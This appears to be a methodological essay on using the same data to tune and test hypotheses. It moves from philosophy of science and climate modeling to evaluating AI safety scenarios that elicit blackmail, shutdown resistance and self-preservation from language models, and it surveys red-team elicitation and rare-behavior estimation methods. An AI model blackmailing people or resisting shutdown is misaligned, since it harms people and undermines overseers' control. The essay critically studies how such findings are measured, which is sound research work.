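In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), the philosophers Hitchcock and Sober question whether severity separates the good cases from the bad. In their example, Marsha measures her desk with a tape, reads 150 centimeters and infers that its length is between 149 and 151 centimeters. She is very rarely off by more than a centimeter, so Mayo should count this as a severe test. Mayo's definition depends on how probable such a good fit would be if the hypothesis were false, and Hitchcock and Sober think this condition can be read in two ways.

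They call one the non-rigid reading, which covers whatever hypothesis Marsha would have proposed. If the desk had been 200 centimeters long, she would have measured 200 and proposed 200. A good fit was therefore certain, so on this reading her careful measurement has no severity. The rigid reading covers only the hypothesis she did propose. Her measurement passes on this reading, because a desk of another length would almost never measure 150. But the hunt through 20 factors wrongly passes too, because chance would produce that particular difference only 5% of the time.

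Mayo rejects both readings and says we should calculate how often the procedure would infer a false hypothesis. Marsha's procedure rarely does so, while the hunters' procedure often does. Marsha would have reported 200 centimeters for a desk of that length, but this is no criticism of her, since a good measurement should do that. Mayo thinks people confuse the probability that a procedure will produce a hypothesis that fits, which is 1 by definition, with the probability that the hypothesis it produces will be false.

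This reply deals with Marsha but leaves a difficulty with the hunters. Mayo says her requirement can also be applied to a particular hypothesis, by calculating how often the procedure would infer that hypothesis if it were false. If feeding makes no difference, the search will name psychological problems only about 3% of the time (a twentieth of 64%), because it usually names another factor or none. By that calculation, the finding seems to have passed a severe test. The 36% figure comes from counting every false report the search could have made.

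That is surely the right way to judge a search, but someone must still decide where the search begins and ends. If the same researchers had looked at 20 other measures the year before, those might belong in the calculation too. Mayo concedes that describing the relevant procedure can take some work, and that in many cases there is no general method for calculating how double use changes the error rate. She had once expected to find one in statistics. Her requirement is most useful when there is a good record of the search.

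### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober have their own explanation of why predictions seem to count for more, based on overfitting, which happens when a flexible model matches accidental features of the data that won't recur. Suppose a quantity is exactly $2x$, but each measurement is off by 1, so that at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ the readings are 3, 3, 7 and 7. A cubic curve has four free parameters and can pass through all four points. The best straight line, $y = 1.6x + 1$, misses every point, by up to 1.2. At $x = 5$, where the true value is 10, the line predicts 9 and the cubic predicts −5.

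Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist fails to guard against overfitting. If she fits a model to part of the data and the model predicts the rest, she probably did not overfit. If she fits it to all the data, she may have been just as careful, but nobody can tell from the fit alone. So a successful prediction is evidence that she used a good method. On this account, a reader who already knows that her method controls overfitting has much less reason to ask for a successful prediction, and fitting all the data can even be better because it gives more precise estimates.

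A successful prediction is more informative the more often an overfitted model would have failed it. If the two parts of the data share accidental features, for instance because they come from the same faulty instrument, an overfitted model may predict the second part very well.

Some machine learning models fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well, which researchers call benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalize better. The number of free parameters can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will predict, and its performance on data not used to fit it is more dependable.

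### A classical test in a humidity study

Many climate scientists use a standard hypothesis test to tune a model and confirm it with the same data. They reject any instance of the model that would make the observations too improbable. Steele and Werndl discuss a 2007 study by Willett and colleagues of specific humidity, the mass of water vapor in a given mass of moist air. The researchers wanted to know why humidity near the Earth's surface rose between 1973 and 2003. They compared two versions of a climate model from Britain's Hadley Centre, one with human and natural influences and one with natural influences alone.

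Each influence has a fingerprint, a characteristic pattern of change over the Earth's surface and through time. The climate model supplied these patterns but not the size of the response to each influence, so the researchers estimated the sizes from the humidity record. The best fit had a factor of 1.12 for human influences and 2.22 for natural ones. The researchers also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each factor, which contains the values that the data don't reject.

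Neither interval contained zero. Every model with natural influences alone has a human factor of zero, so the test rejected all of them. Willett and colleagues concluded that the humidity trend could be explained only with both kinds of influence. They used the same record to tune the two factors and as evidence for including both. Mayo can accept this double use, because if human influences had no effect on humidity, the interval for their factor would exclude zero only about 5% of the time.

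Steele and Werndl describe a second study from 2007, in which Stone and colleagues applied the same kind of test to global temperatures from 1940 to 2005. The models could include or exclude each of four influences (greenhouse gases, sulfate emissions, volcanic aerosols and solar radiation), which gives 16 families. The intervals for all except solar radiation excluded zero. Mayo's worry about hunting applies because the study tested four influences. If none of them mattered and the intervals were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero about 19% of the time. But three or more would do so only about once in 2,000 studies, so luck in the search is a poor explanation of this result.

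The test assumes that the largest family contains the truth, so it can't count against that family, and it can compare a family only with smaller versions of itself. It also doesn't correct for the greater ease of fitting a family with more free parameters. The lack of a correction probably made no difference in the humidity study. The record was long, the larger family had only one extra parameter, and every instance with natural influences alone fitted badly, so Steele and Werndl expect that a stricter method would also have favoured the larger family.

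### Leave-one-out cross-validation

In cross-validation, researchers set aside one observation, tune each family of models to the rest and record how far the tuned model's prediction is from the missing observation. They repeat this for every observation and average each family's errors. They expect the family with the lowest average to predict new data best, so they tune it again, this time to all the data.

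Steele and Werndl illustrate this with six observations of a quantity $z$ that may depend on $x$ and $y$. The larger family is $z = ax + by + c$. The simpler one leaves out $y$, which is the same as setting $b$ to zero, so the best instance of the larger family always fits at least as well. In the table, each error is the distance between an observation and the prediction from the other five.

| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Error of the larger family | Error of the simpler family |
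|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 190 | 27.8 | 15.7 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 210 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| 200 | 100 | 410 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 200 | 190 | 32.0 | 15.7 |
| Average | | | 19.0 | 13.8 |

(Steele and Werndl print the two values of 190 as 199, but their fitted models and scores follow from 190. The simpler family wins either way.)

When the last observation is left out, the best instance of the larger family is $z = 1.96x + 0.12y + 2$, which predicts 222 for that observation. The observed value is 190. In the other five observations, $z$ happened to rise slightly with $y$, and the larger family fitted that trend. The simpler family could not, so it missed by only 15.7. When both are tuned on all six observations, the larger family fits slightly better, with an average squared error of 84.8 against 86.3, but it predicts worse because its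 extra parameter mostly fits chance patterns in the data.

Use-novelty matters in every round of cross-validation, because the observation used to test the model was not used to tune it. But by the end, each observation has been used both to tune the model and to choose between model families. Steele and Werndl conclude that novel data can have a special role even if double-counting is allowed.

Some writers, including Worrall, have suggested tuning on only as many observations as there are free parameters and testing on the rest. Steele and Werndl object that, for the larger family, this would measure how well a model tuned to three observations predicts, whereas the scientist will use a model tuned to all six. Setting aside one observation at a time comes closest to judging the model she will use.

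### The Akaike criterion

The Akaike information criterion sets no data aside. Researchers tune each family to all the observations, take the logarithm of the probability that the best instance gives them, and subtract the number of free parameters:

$$\text{score} = \ln L - p$$

$L$ is the highest likelihood that any instance of the family achieves, $p$ is the number of free parameters, and the family with the higher score wins. (Software usually reports this score multiplied by −2, in which case lower is better.)

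The subtraction corrects for the double use of the data. Suppose someone measures a quantity $\mu$ a total of $n$ times, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and takes the average $\bar{x}$ as her estimate. The average always fits her own measurements at least as well as the true value does. Its log-likelihood is higher by

$$\frac{n}{2}(\bar{x} - \mu)^2$$

which comes to one half on average, because the variance of $\bar{x}$ is $1/n$. If she makes $n$ new measurements, the old average will fit them worse than the true value does, again by one half on average. The fit to her original data therefore overstates the fit to new data by 1. Each additional parameter adds about 1 more.

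In the six-point example, the log-likelihood is −21.84 for the larger family and −21.89 for the simpler one. Subtracting the number of parameters, three for the larger family and two for the simpler one, gives scores of −24.84 and −23.89, so the simpler family again scores higher. For the larger family to score higher, its extra parameter would have had to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1, but the increase was only 0.05. Steele and Werndl use a version for small samples, which subtracts 9 for the larger family and 4 for the simpler one, so the simpler family leads by a wider margin.

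According to *Model Selection*, the subtraction corrects for the danger of overfitting, which grows with the number of hypotheses in the family. The criterion doesn't assume that nature is simple, and the chapter denies any universal principle in favor of simple hypotheses. With a large sample, the Akaike criterion and leave-one-out cross-validation give approximately the same results. Steele and Werndl therefore say that use-novelty still plays a part in the criterion, even though all the data have been used twice.

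The Bayesian information criterion penalizes each parameter by $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$, or about 3.5 with 1,000 observations. Researchers choose it when they want to identify the true family, and the Akaike criterion when they want accurate predictions. The right penalty therefore depends on the researcher's goal.

Both cross-validation and the Akaike criterion assume that the observations are independent and that new data will come from the same source as the old. Neither assumption fits climate records well. Warm years tend to follow warm years, so a model fitted to the years on either side of a left-out year can predict it easily. The climate of 2100 will also differ from that of the years in the record.

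Neither method automatically penalizes a researcher for families he tried and dropped. In a large sample, a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, enough to improve the Akaike score, about 16% of the time. A researcher who tries 20 useless parameters separately has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that improves the score. If he reports only that family and its score, he has done what the hunters did with their 20 measures, and readers can't detect it from the score.

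When a scenario has been revised, these rules require an estimate of how often the same search would have produced the target behavior if the claim about the language model were false. This test is much harder to pass for a claim that the model has a standing drive to preserve itself than for an existence claim, because a team that keeps closing off the harmless options might get the same transcript from a model without such a drive. To make the estimate, a reader needs to know the final wording, which changes the team was willing to make, and when it would have given up.

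## Calculating what a scenario is worth when many versions were tried

The comparison between scenario writers and climate modelers becomes less exact once versions fail, because scenario writers change the experiment and climate modelers change the model. A modeler who discards a parameter value gives up a hypothesis, but a scenario writer who discards a version gives up an observation that the AI model did not blackmail anyone in that situation. If a writer discards twenty versions, a calculation of what the final result is worth has to account for all twenty observations.

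### Three ways to read a version

One can read a version as a free parameter, a guess at the situation that triggers a disposition. This reading fits Worrall's rule most easily. But a climate parameter stays in the model after tuning and affects every later simulation, while "Version 21" describes a single situation. We can't infer anything about other situations from it without a theory of which of its features mattered.

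Researchers who speak of bringing out what is already in the model treat a version more like the setting of an instrument. Someone looking for bacteria turns the focus knob of a microscope until a sharp shape appears, and doesn't treat the earlier blurred views as evidence that there are no bacteria. That is reasonable because opticians know what focusing does, and anyone can check with a clean slide that the knob doesn't create shapes. Scenario writers rarely have a similar check. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that there are at least two explanations when a model resists shutdown in a constructed set-up. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or people may be able to manipulate it into almost any behavior with an environment built for the purpose, in which case the result isn't specific to self-preservation.

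We can also treat each version as one item in a sample of the situations the team might have described. The aim is then to estimate what share of those situations would bring out the behavior, and failed versions count as much as successful ones. A team that publishes only the successful version is like a pollster who interviews people until one of them supports the candidate and then publishes only that interview. This interpretation also has a weakness, because writers don't choose their versions at random, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, so it is a good place to start.

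### An invented example with a broad and a narrow disposition

Suppose that a language model's disposition to blackmail is either broad or narrow. If it is broad, 20% of the versions a team might write would bring out the behavior. If it is narrow, 1% would. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the versions are independent and that the team runs each one often enough to see whether it works.

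If the very first version works, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.01, so the result favors the broad disposition by 20 to 1.

Now suppose that the team was prepared to write up to 200 versions, and that a reader knows only that one of them worked. The reader has to compare the chances that such a search succeeds at all:

$$\frac{1-0.8^{200}}{1-0.99^{200}} \approx \frac{1}{0.87} \approx 1.15$$

A search of this length succeeds 87% of the time even if the disposition is narrow, so its success is almost no evidence that the disposition is broad. It would raise a reader's probability that the disposition is broad from 50% to about 54%. If the team had been prepared to write only 20 versions, the search would have succeeded 18% of the time with a narrow disposition, and the likelihood ratio would be 5.4. A reader who knows nothing else about the search therefore needs to know how many versions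 the team was prepared to write, not just how many it wrote.

A reader who knows which version worked first can do much better. If it was version $k$, then $k-1$ versions failed before it, and the ratio is

$$20 \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.99}\right)^{k-1}$$

| First version that worked | Ratio, broad to narrow | Probability of "broad" for a reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 5 | 8.5 | 90% |
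| 15 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 21 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 4% |

Each failure multiplies the ratio by about 0.81, so fourteen failures almost exactly cancel one success. For the team that first saw blackmail in its twenty-first version, the record favors the narrow disposition by about 3.5 to 1. If the first success comes at version 30, the record favors it by about 24 to 1, although the transcripts may be just as alarming as those of a scenario that worked immediately.

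Evidence against a breadth of 20% is not automatically evidence for 1%, because the breadth could be something else, such as 5% of versions that would work. A first success at version 30 favors 5% over 20% by more than 35 to 1, and 5% over 1% by about 1.5 to 1. Someone who initially considered every breadth from 0 to 100% equally plausible would expect a breadth of about 67% if the first version succeeded, and about 6% if the first success came at version 30.

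### The three rules applied to this record

Worrall's rule and the calculation agree in the two extreme cases. The first version had not been tuned, so its success counts in full. When the reader knows only that a long search eventually succeeded, the rule gives the broad disposition no credit and the calculation gives it 1.15, which is close to none.

In between, the rule can be too generous to the broad disposition, because a reader who sets aside every result that guided the revisions also sets aside the failures. For version 30, that means ignoring 29 results that together count against the broad disposition by more than 480 to 1. That reader would give the final success no weight and leave the broad disposition as probable as before, when it should have become much less probable. Worrall could reply that a failed prediction counts against a theory even if someone uses it afterward. But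 his account covers only theories that imply definite results, and the broad disposition doesn't predict success in any one version.

The calculation follows Steele and Werndl's approach. The team used the failures to decide what to write next, and the same failures are also evidence about how broad the disposition is, but each result enters the product only once. The calculation requires someone to supply the 20% and the 1%. A defender of the blackmail study could say that a disposition triggered by 5% of situations is already broad enough to worry about, and a success with the first version would then favor it over the narrow one by only 5 to 1. No theory of language models settles these numbers, so a careful reader tries several and checks whether the answer changes.

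Mayo would ask how often the procedure passes a false claim. Suppose the team calls a model's disposition broad if any of 200 versions works. The team would be wrong about 87% of narrow models, so the claim has a severity of 13%. If they called it broad only when the first version worked, they would be wrong about 1% of narrow models, and the severity would be 99%.

At version 15, her measure and the likelihood ratio seem to disagree. A narrow model would produce a success by then only 14% of the time, so the claim that the breadth exceeds 1% has a severity of 86%. Yet the likelihood ratio between the two dispositions is 1, because each makes a first success at exactly version 15 about 0.9% probable. The claim that the breadth is below 20% also has a high severity, about 96%, because a broad model would usually have produced a success sooner. The two approaches can therefore agree that the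 breadth is probably between 1% and 20%. The likelihood ratio looked neutral because it compared only two hypotheses, which fit the result about equally badly.

### Stopping at the first success

In the example, the team stops as soon as it gets what it wanted. Bayesians hold, against Mayo, that this makes no difference to the evidence, and the example shows why. Compare two teams that both end up with 29 failures and one success. The first had decided beforehand to write exactly 30 versions. The second would have continued until something worked. If $p$ is the breadth of the disposition, the probabilities of the two results are

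$$30\,p\,(1-p)^{29} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p\,(1-p)^{29}$$

The first includes a factor of 30 because the success could have come at any of the 30 places. This factor is the same for a broad and a narrow disposition, so it cancels in the ratio, and both teams get 0.04. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage stated the general principle in the early 1960s, in a passage quoted in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on Mayo's website. They said that if someone collects data until a condition is met, and it was bound to be met eventually, the data mean exactly what they would have meant with a sample size fixed in advance. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* defends the same view.

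Hiding the failures does mislead readers. If the second team reports only version 30, a reader who takes it for the first attempt will calculate a ratio of 20, when the full record gives 0.04. That overstates the evidence for the more alarming conclusion by a factor of more than 480. The first team would mislead readers just as badly if it wrote its planned 30 versions and published only the one that worked. On this view, the error comes from leaving out the failures, and stopping at the first success does no harm if the team publishes its log.

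There is also a limit to how often a persistent but honest team can mislead a Bayesian. Any record that favors the broad disposition by at least 20 to 1 is, by definition, at most 1/20 as probable under the narrow disposition as under the broad one. The total probability of all such records under the broad disposition can't exceed 1, so under the narrow one it can't exceed 1/20. If the narrow disposition is the true one, the team will reach 20 to 1 in favor of the broad one at most 5% of the time, however long it continues and whatever its reason for stopping. In the example, it does so only if the first version works, which has a probability of 1%.

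Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it goes wrong, share Mayo's view that the stopping rule matters. Suppose each of the two teams tests whether the disposition is broad. If it is, a team that planned 30 versions would get at most one success about 1.1% of the time, while a team that searched until its first success would need 30 or more versions about 0.15% of the time. The teams have the same thirty results, but the second can reject a broad disposition at a significance level about seven times stricter.

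Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, adds that ignoring the stopping rule allows very unreliable experiments to confirm a hypothesis strongly, and treats experiments that differ greatly in reliability as equally good evidence. The limit of 1 in 20 partly addresses this objection, but only when each hypothesis gives every record a definite probability. If "broad" covers many possible breadths, the limit depends on how a reader spreads the prior probability over them, and badly chosen priors can do worse than 1 in 20.

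Katie Steele, who wrote the climate papers with Werndl, defends the Bayesian side. In *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference* (2013), she argues that once a result is in, the results that might have occurred instead are relevant only in classical statistics, but that both Bayesians and classical statisticians need to consider them when choosing which experiment to run. She thinks this weakens the argument from persistent experimenters, and offers three explanations of why even people with Bayesian sympathies find the intuition against such experimenters appealing.

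Her point about planning applies to scenarios. Suppose a funder can pay for a search of up to 200 versions that will report only whether any of them worked. A Bayesian can calculate beforehand that the answer has an 87% chance of being yes if the disposition is narrow and an almost 100% chance if it is broad. The answer will be nearly worthless, so the funder should ask for a full log or spend the money on something else. Mayo would give the same advice. Much of the suspicion of persistent researchers may also come from experience, since people who keep going until they get a result have often failed to mention how long it took.

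### Errors by the judge

None of this affects an existence claim, because one genuine case establishes it no matter how many versions were tried. The only remaining question is whether the case is genuine.

If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless transcripts, the same search through 200 versions with 100 runs each will produce about 100 false alarms. These can't explain 96 hits from a single version, because they are spread over the whole search. Each batch of 100 runs will contain 0.5 false alarms on average, and the chance that one batch contains 96 is so small that no feasible number of versions would make it likely.

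Low counts are much less reliable. A batch of 100 harmless runs has a 1.4% chance of containing three or more false alarms. Across 200 versions, the chance that at least one reaches three is about 94%. A team that searches for any sign of the behavior and then reports "3% of runs" may have found only its judge's mistakes. Someone therefore has to read those three transcripts.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are random. They may not be, because a search that keeps whatever the judge scores highly also keeps whatever the judge misreads. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *WeirdChat*, where they used automated search to collect over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in language models. They found that the searches often exploit gaps in the judge's instructions, especially when the behavior is hard to elicit. For example, their first judge for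 self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. If a scenario invites responses that the judge misclassifies in this way, nearly all of its runs could be false alarms, even with a count of 96 in 100.

To prevent this, a person read the transcripts the search had found and marked whether each one showed the behavior. A language model then revised the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with the person. This check catches false alarms but not missed cases, which is enough to show that a behavior exists. Chowdhury and colleagues then estimated the rate of each behavior from fresh responses, and found that some occurred in 1% of responses and others in almost all of them.

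### Revisions that build on one another

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that versions are independent. Real versions are developed from earlier ones, which can raise or lower the ratio. This gives even Bayesians a reason to examine the whole search. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Stopping rules Bayesian analysis* (2014) identifies two places where a stopping rule enters a Bayesian analysis, inference and model checking. Here, the model to check is the assumption that every version had the same chance of working, whatever came before it.

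The twenty failures of the team whose twenty-first version was the first to work may have been small variations on one plot, so similar that they were bound to fail together. In that case they count as a single failure, and the twenty-first version, which has a new plot, is in effect the second attempt. The ratio is then 20 for the success times 0.81 for the single failure, or about 16.

Or perhaps the team read the transcripts after each failure, saw how the model had avoided blackmail, and closed off that way out. After twenty rounds, the scenario might be so constraining that a broad and a narrow model would blackmail equally often. The success in version 21 would then have a ratio of 1, so it would not be evidence for either model. The twenty failures still count if they were separate attempts, and together they give a ratio of about 0.014.

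| Assumption about the 21 versions | Ratio, broad to narrow |
|---|---|
| The first 20 were variations on one idea and failed together | 16 |
| All 21 were independent | 0.28 |
| The last would have worked on either kind of model | 0.014 |

Calculations based on the same number of versions give answers that differ by a factor of more than 1,000. A reader who learns only that a team tried 21 versions therefore knows very little more than one who has no number. A description of each change and the rate after it is more useful.

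Some evidence suggests that a model can respond very differently to similar wordings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the model, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. If scenarios behave the same way, a team that changes only a few phrases may be trying something new, and twenty failed variations on one plot count for more than a single failure. However, scenarios are much longer than the requests in that study, so one phrase may matter less.

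The blackmail study is probably closer to the last row of the table, because the changes Anthropic listed all removed alternatives to blackmail. The final 96% is therefore weak evidence of a broad disposition, and the early versions deserve more attention. The veiled threat in the original computer demonstration came before the long series of revisions, so it may be better evidence of how broad the disposition is than the final figure, though it is unclear how many attempts it took.

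### Control searches and the difficulty of eliciting a behavior

A team can run control searches, using the same budget, writers and willingness to revise, for behaviors that nobody believes the model is inclined to. The share of these searches that succeed is an estimate of how often a search succeeds when the model has no disposition toward the behavior.

Suppose a team searches for ten control behaviors and finds eight. The success of the main search can then favor a real self-preservation drive by a factor of at most about 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, even if a model with that drive would certainly give in. If the team finds only one of the ten, the limit rises to about 10, though ten searches give only a rough estimate.

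*BLOOM-WILT* provides a small-scale example. This automated search, built on the auditing tool Bloom, looked for eight behaviors in four language models, including self-preservation, strategic deception and, as a harmless control, a habit of bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. The control had the same procedure and computing budget as the other behaviors. For every combination of model and behavior, including the control, the search produced at least a few transcripts with the highest possible score. In one goblin transcript, a student asked for a rigorous account of how food browns, and the model compared the reaction to the social life of a goblin tribe.

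A top-scoring transcript of self-preservation from this search is therefore poor evidence of a special drive, because the same method would also find one about goblins. This result only partly applies to hand-written scenarios, because the models were small and the search also influenced which words the model chose, which a scenario writer can't do. Developers also train models not to blackmail people but rarely train them not to mention goblins, so a search for goblins should succeed more often whatever the model's drives are. A better control for blackmail would be another harmful act that training discourages equally but that wouldn't save the agent from replacement, such as leaking the payroll to a stranger.

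A team can also use the difficulty of the search as a measurement. It would report how many versions, or how many hours of skilled work, it took before the behavior appeared, and compare that figure across behaviors or models. This is the natural way to measure a safeguard, but the figure depends on the attacker. *BLOOM-WILT* notes that an auditing model can't elicit anything through a strategy it doesn't think of, so a behavior that is hard for one auditor to find may be easy for a better one.

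How difficult it seems to elicit harmful answers from a model can also depend on the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The order of two of the models reversed after about 1,000 answers per request. A comparison made at one number of attempts may therefore mislead at another, so a curve of successes against attempts is safer than a single number.

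### Estimating how rare the successful situations are

Several groups have tried to estimate the probability of rare behavior directly. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, developed the propensity bound. According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the bound is a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce trains agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behavior, and uses the bound to guide their search. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains that the agents need this guide because, when a behavior almost never occurs, nearly every attempt gets no reward and the agents have nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore samples from a second model, the proposal model, which is more likely to show the behavior.

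The simplest bound of this kind works as follows. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model under study gives response $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the proposal model does. If the proposal model gives only responses that show the behavior $B$, then

$$\log \Pr(B) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

The right side is an average over the proposal model's responses. If the model under study is always a thousand times less likely than the proposal model to give such a response, the behavior occurs in at least 1 in 1,000 responses to that prompt. This bound can be estimated without waiting for the model under study to produce the behavior. But it applies to one prompt at a time, and the agents chose the prompt because it worked, so it doesn't show how many other prompts would elicit the behavior. Requiring realistic prompts helps somewhat, because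 it keeps the search out of situations that no user would create.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the spread over prompts. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to the query shows the behavior. A query that fails in a hundred runs may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, so measuring this probability for the failed queries in a search provides information. Jones and colleagues sample many queries from one source, measure the elicitation probability of each and look at how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger.

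Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They found that, for large $n$, $-\log Q(n)$ falls by about the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. In an invented example, one generator produces 1,000 office scenarios. The elicitation probability is above 0.1% for one scenario in 100 and above 1% for one in 1,000. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold step multiplies them by two thirds. One scenario in 10,000 should then exceed about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 about 13%.

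The same line can also show roughly how rare a hand-written scenario is. If a team's final version produces blackmail in half its runs, extending the line to 50% gives a rarity of about one scenario in 47 million. The team's revisions would then have led to a situation that someone drawing scenarios at random would almost never encounter. The figure is only a rough indication, because it extrapolates by more than four orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over only three.

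The forecasts did fairly well within their range. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also had a language model write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions in situations that tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. They caution that a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

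The method assumes that the queries in testing and in use come from the same source, and it relies on only the ten highest values, so an unlucky sample can distort its results. Jones and colleagues also compare it with deliberate searching, which they say can find behaviors too rare to matter in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

Later work has mostly reduced the number of responses needed to measure these rates. Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal activity, and weight each harmful response by $p(y)/q(y)$, so that responses the original model would rarely give count for less. They can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri,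 reports a 30-fold reduction on a small model, using a variant with less safety training. These methods would let a scenario team replace "no blackmail in 50 runs" with an actual rate for each failed version, which the forecasting method needs. An outside reader usually can't run them, because they require the probabilities the model gives to each word and, for Angell and colleagues' method, access to its internal activity.

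In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) argue that automated searches for failures show where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is, because the search moves away from the population it started with. Their method needs only the model's answers and tracks probability as it searches. It draws prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps the fraction that produced the most extreme responses, generates new prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. The estimated probability of the final event is the product of the fractions. If each of three steps keeps the top 10% and 30% of the last group reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

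They tested this on 12 models for two simple faults, extremely long answers and endless repetition, and could estimate their probability with as few as 200 evaluations. Scenario teams could in principle do the same with blackmail. In each round they would write many variants by a stated procedure, record what fraction improved on the last threshold, and publish the fractions with the final version. Ordinary revision doesn't produce these fractions, because a writer who thinks of a better version doesn't know how many worse ones she passed over.

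All of these probabilities depend on which population of situations is sampled. Eshra and colleagues build their prompts from strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so their population does not resemble an office inbox. They warn that their figures are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a fault is in use, and they found that the estimates changed substantially when they changed the prompt distribution. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to realistic situations by reporting how often and how severely a behavior appears across all the scenarios its tool writes, but that frequency still depends on what the generator tends to write. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI has gone further and estimated rates from conversations that resemble real use, but its method loses precision when the behavior is rare enough,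 and that rarity is what leads researchers to revise scenarios.

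## Controlled comparisons on a tuned scenario

A blackmail rate from a tuned scenario depends heavily on which situations the researchers sampled. A comparison within the scenario looks more reliable. In an ablation, researchers remove one feature, such as the threat of replacement, leave the rest alone and run the scenario again. If the model blackmails in 60% of runs with the threat and 10% without it, the threat seems to be a cause of the blackmail, whatever the rate would be in other situations.

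Ablations can separate explanations that a single rate cannot distinguish. Removing a threat to the model should change the rate if the model tends to preserve itself, but not if people can manipulate it into almost any behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues consider a model that interferes with its own shutdown much less often than other models do. It may care less about survival, or it may be more reluctant to disturb any human procedure. Comparing runs in which interference would change the outcome with runs in which it would not could help show which explanation is right.

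Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) write in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* that a control should ideally match the experimental condition in everything except the variable under study. The final texts of a tuned scenario's two arms can meet this standard even if the arms were developed very differently. The team may have revised the arm with the threat a hundred times, keeping whatever raised the rate, and then written the other arm in an afternoon by deleting two emails. This process can produce a difference between the arms that is due to chance, or a real difference that exists only in the version the team kept.

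### Luck in the chosen version

Suppose a team writes 100 versions of a scenario, each of which includes a threat to the model. The true rate of blackmail is 5% in every version, with or without the threat. The team runs each version 20 times and keeps the one with the most blackmail. A single version has a 1.6% chance of producing four or more cases in 20 runs, so the chance that at least one of the 100 does is $1 - 0.984^{100}$, or about 80%.

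The team now has a version with an apparent rate of 20%. It deletes the threat, runs the scenario another 20 times and sees one case. The apparent rate has fallen to 5%, but it would probably have fallen by a similar amount if the team had deleted nothing, because the first batch's rate was, by chance, the highest of a hundred and the second batch wasn't selected for its result.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The team can avoid the error by setting aside the runs it used to choose the version and collecting new runs for both arms, which in this example would both come out near 5%. Collecting new runs for only the arm without the threat would leave the error in place. Larger batches also reduce the error. With 1,000 runs per version, the highest rate among the 100 versions would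 probably be just under 7%.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

The term for this kind of mistake, circular analysis, comes from neuroscience. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against using the same data to select something and then to measure it, which they also called double dipping. A brain scan typically covers about 100,000 small cubes, or voxels, so researchers often analyze only the voxels that respond in an experiment. If they measure the response with the same data they used to pick the voxels, they partly measure the noise that got those voxels picked.

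Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem on scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first selected, from all the data, the voxels that differed between any two conditions. Then they used half of the data to learn the typical brain pattern for each condition and tried to recognize the conditions in the other half. They identified both the category of the object and the kind of judgment with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the voxels with independent data, accuracy fell to about 75% for the category and to chance for the judgment. Splitting the data had not prevented the problem because the selection had already used both halves.

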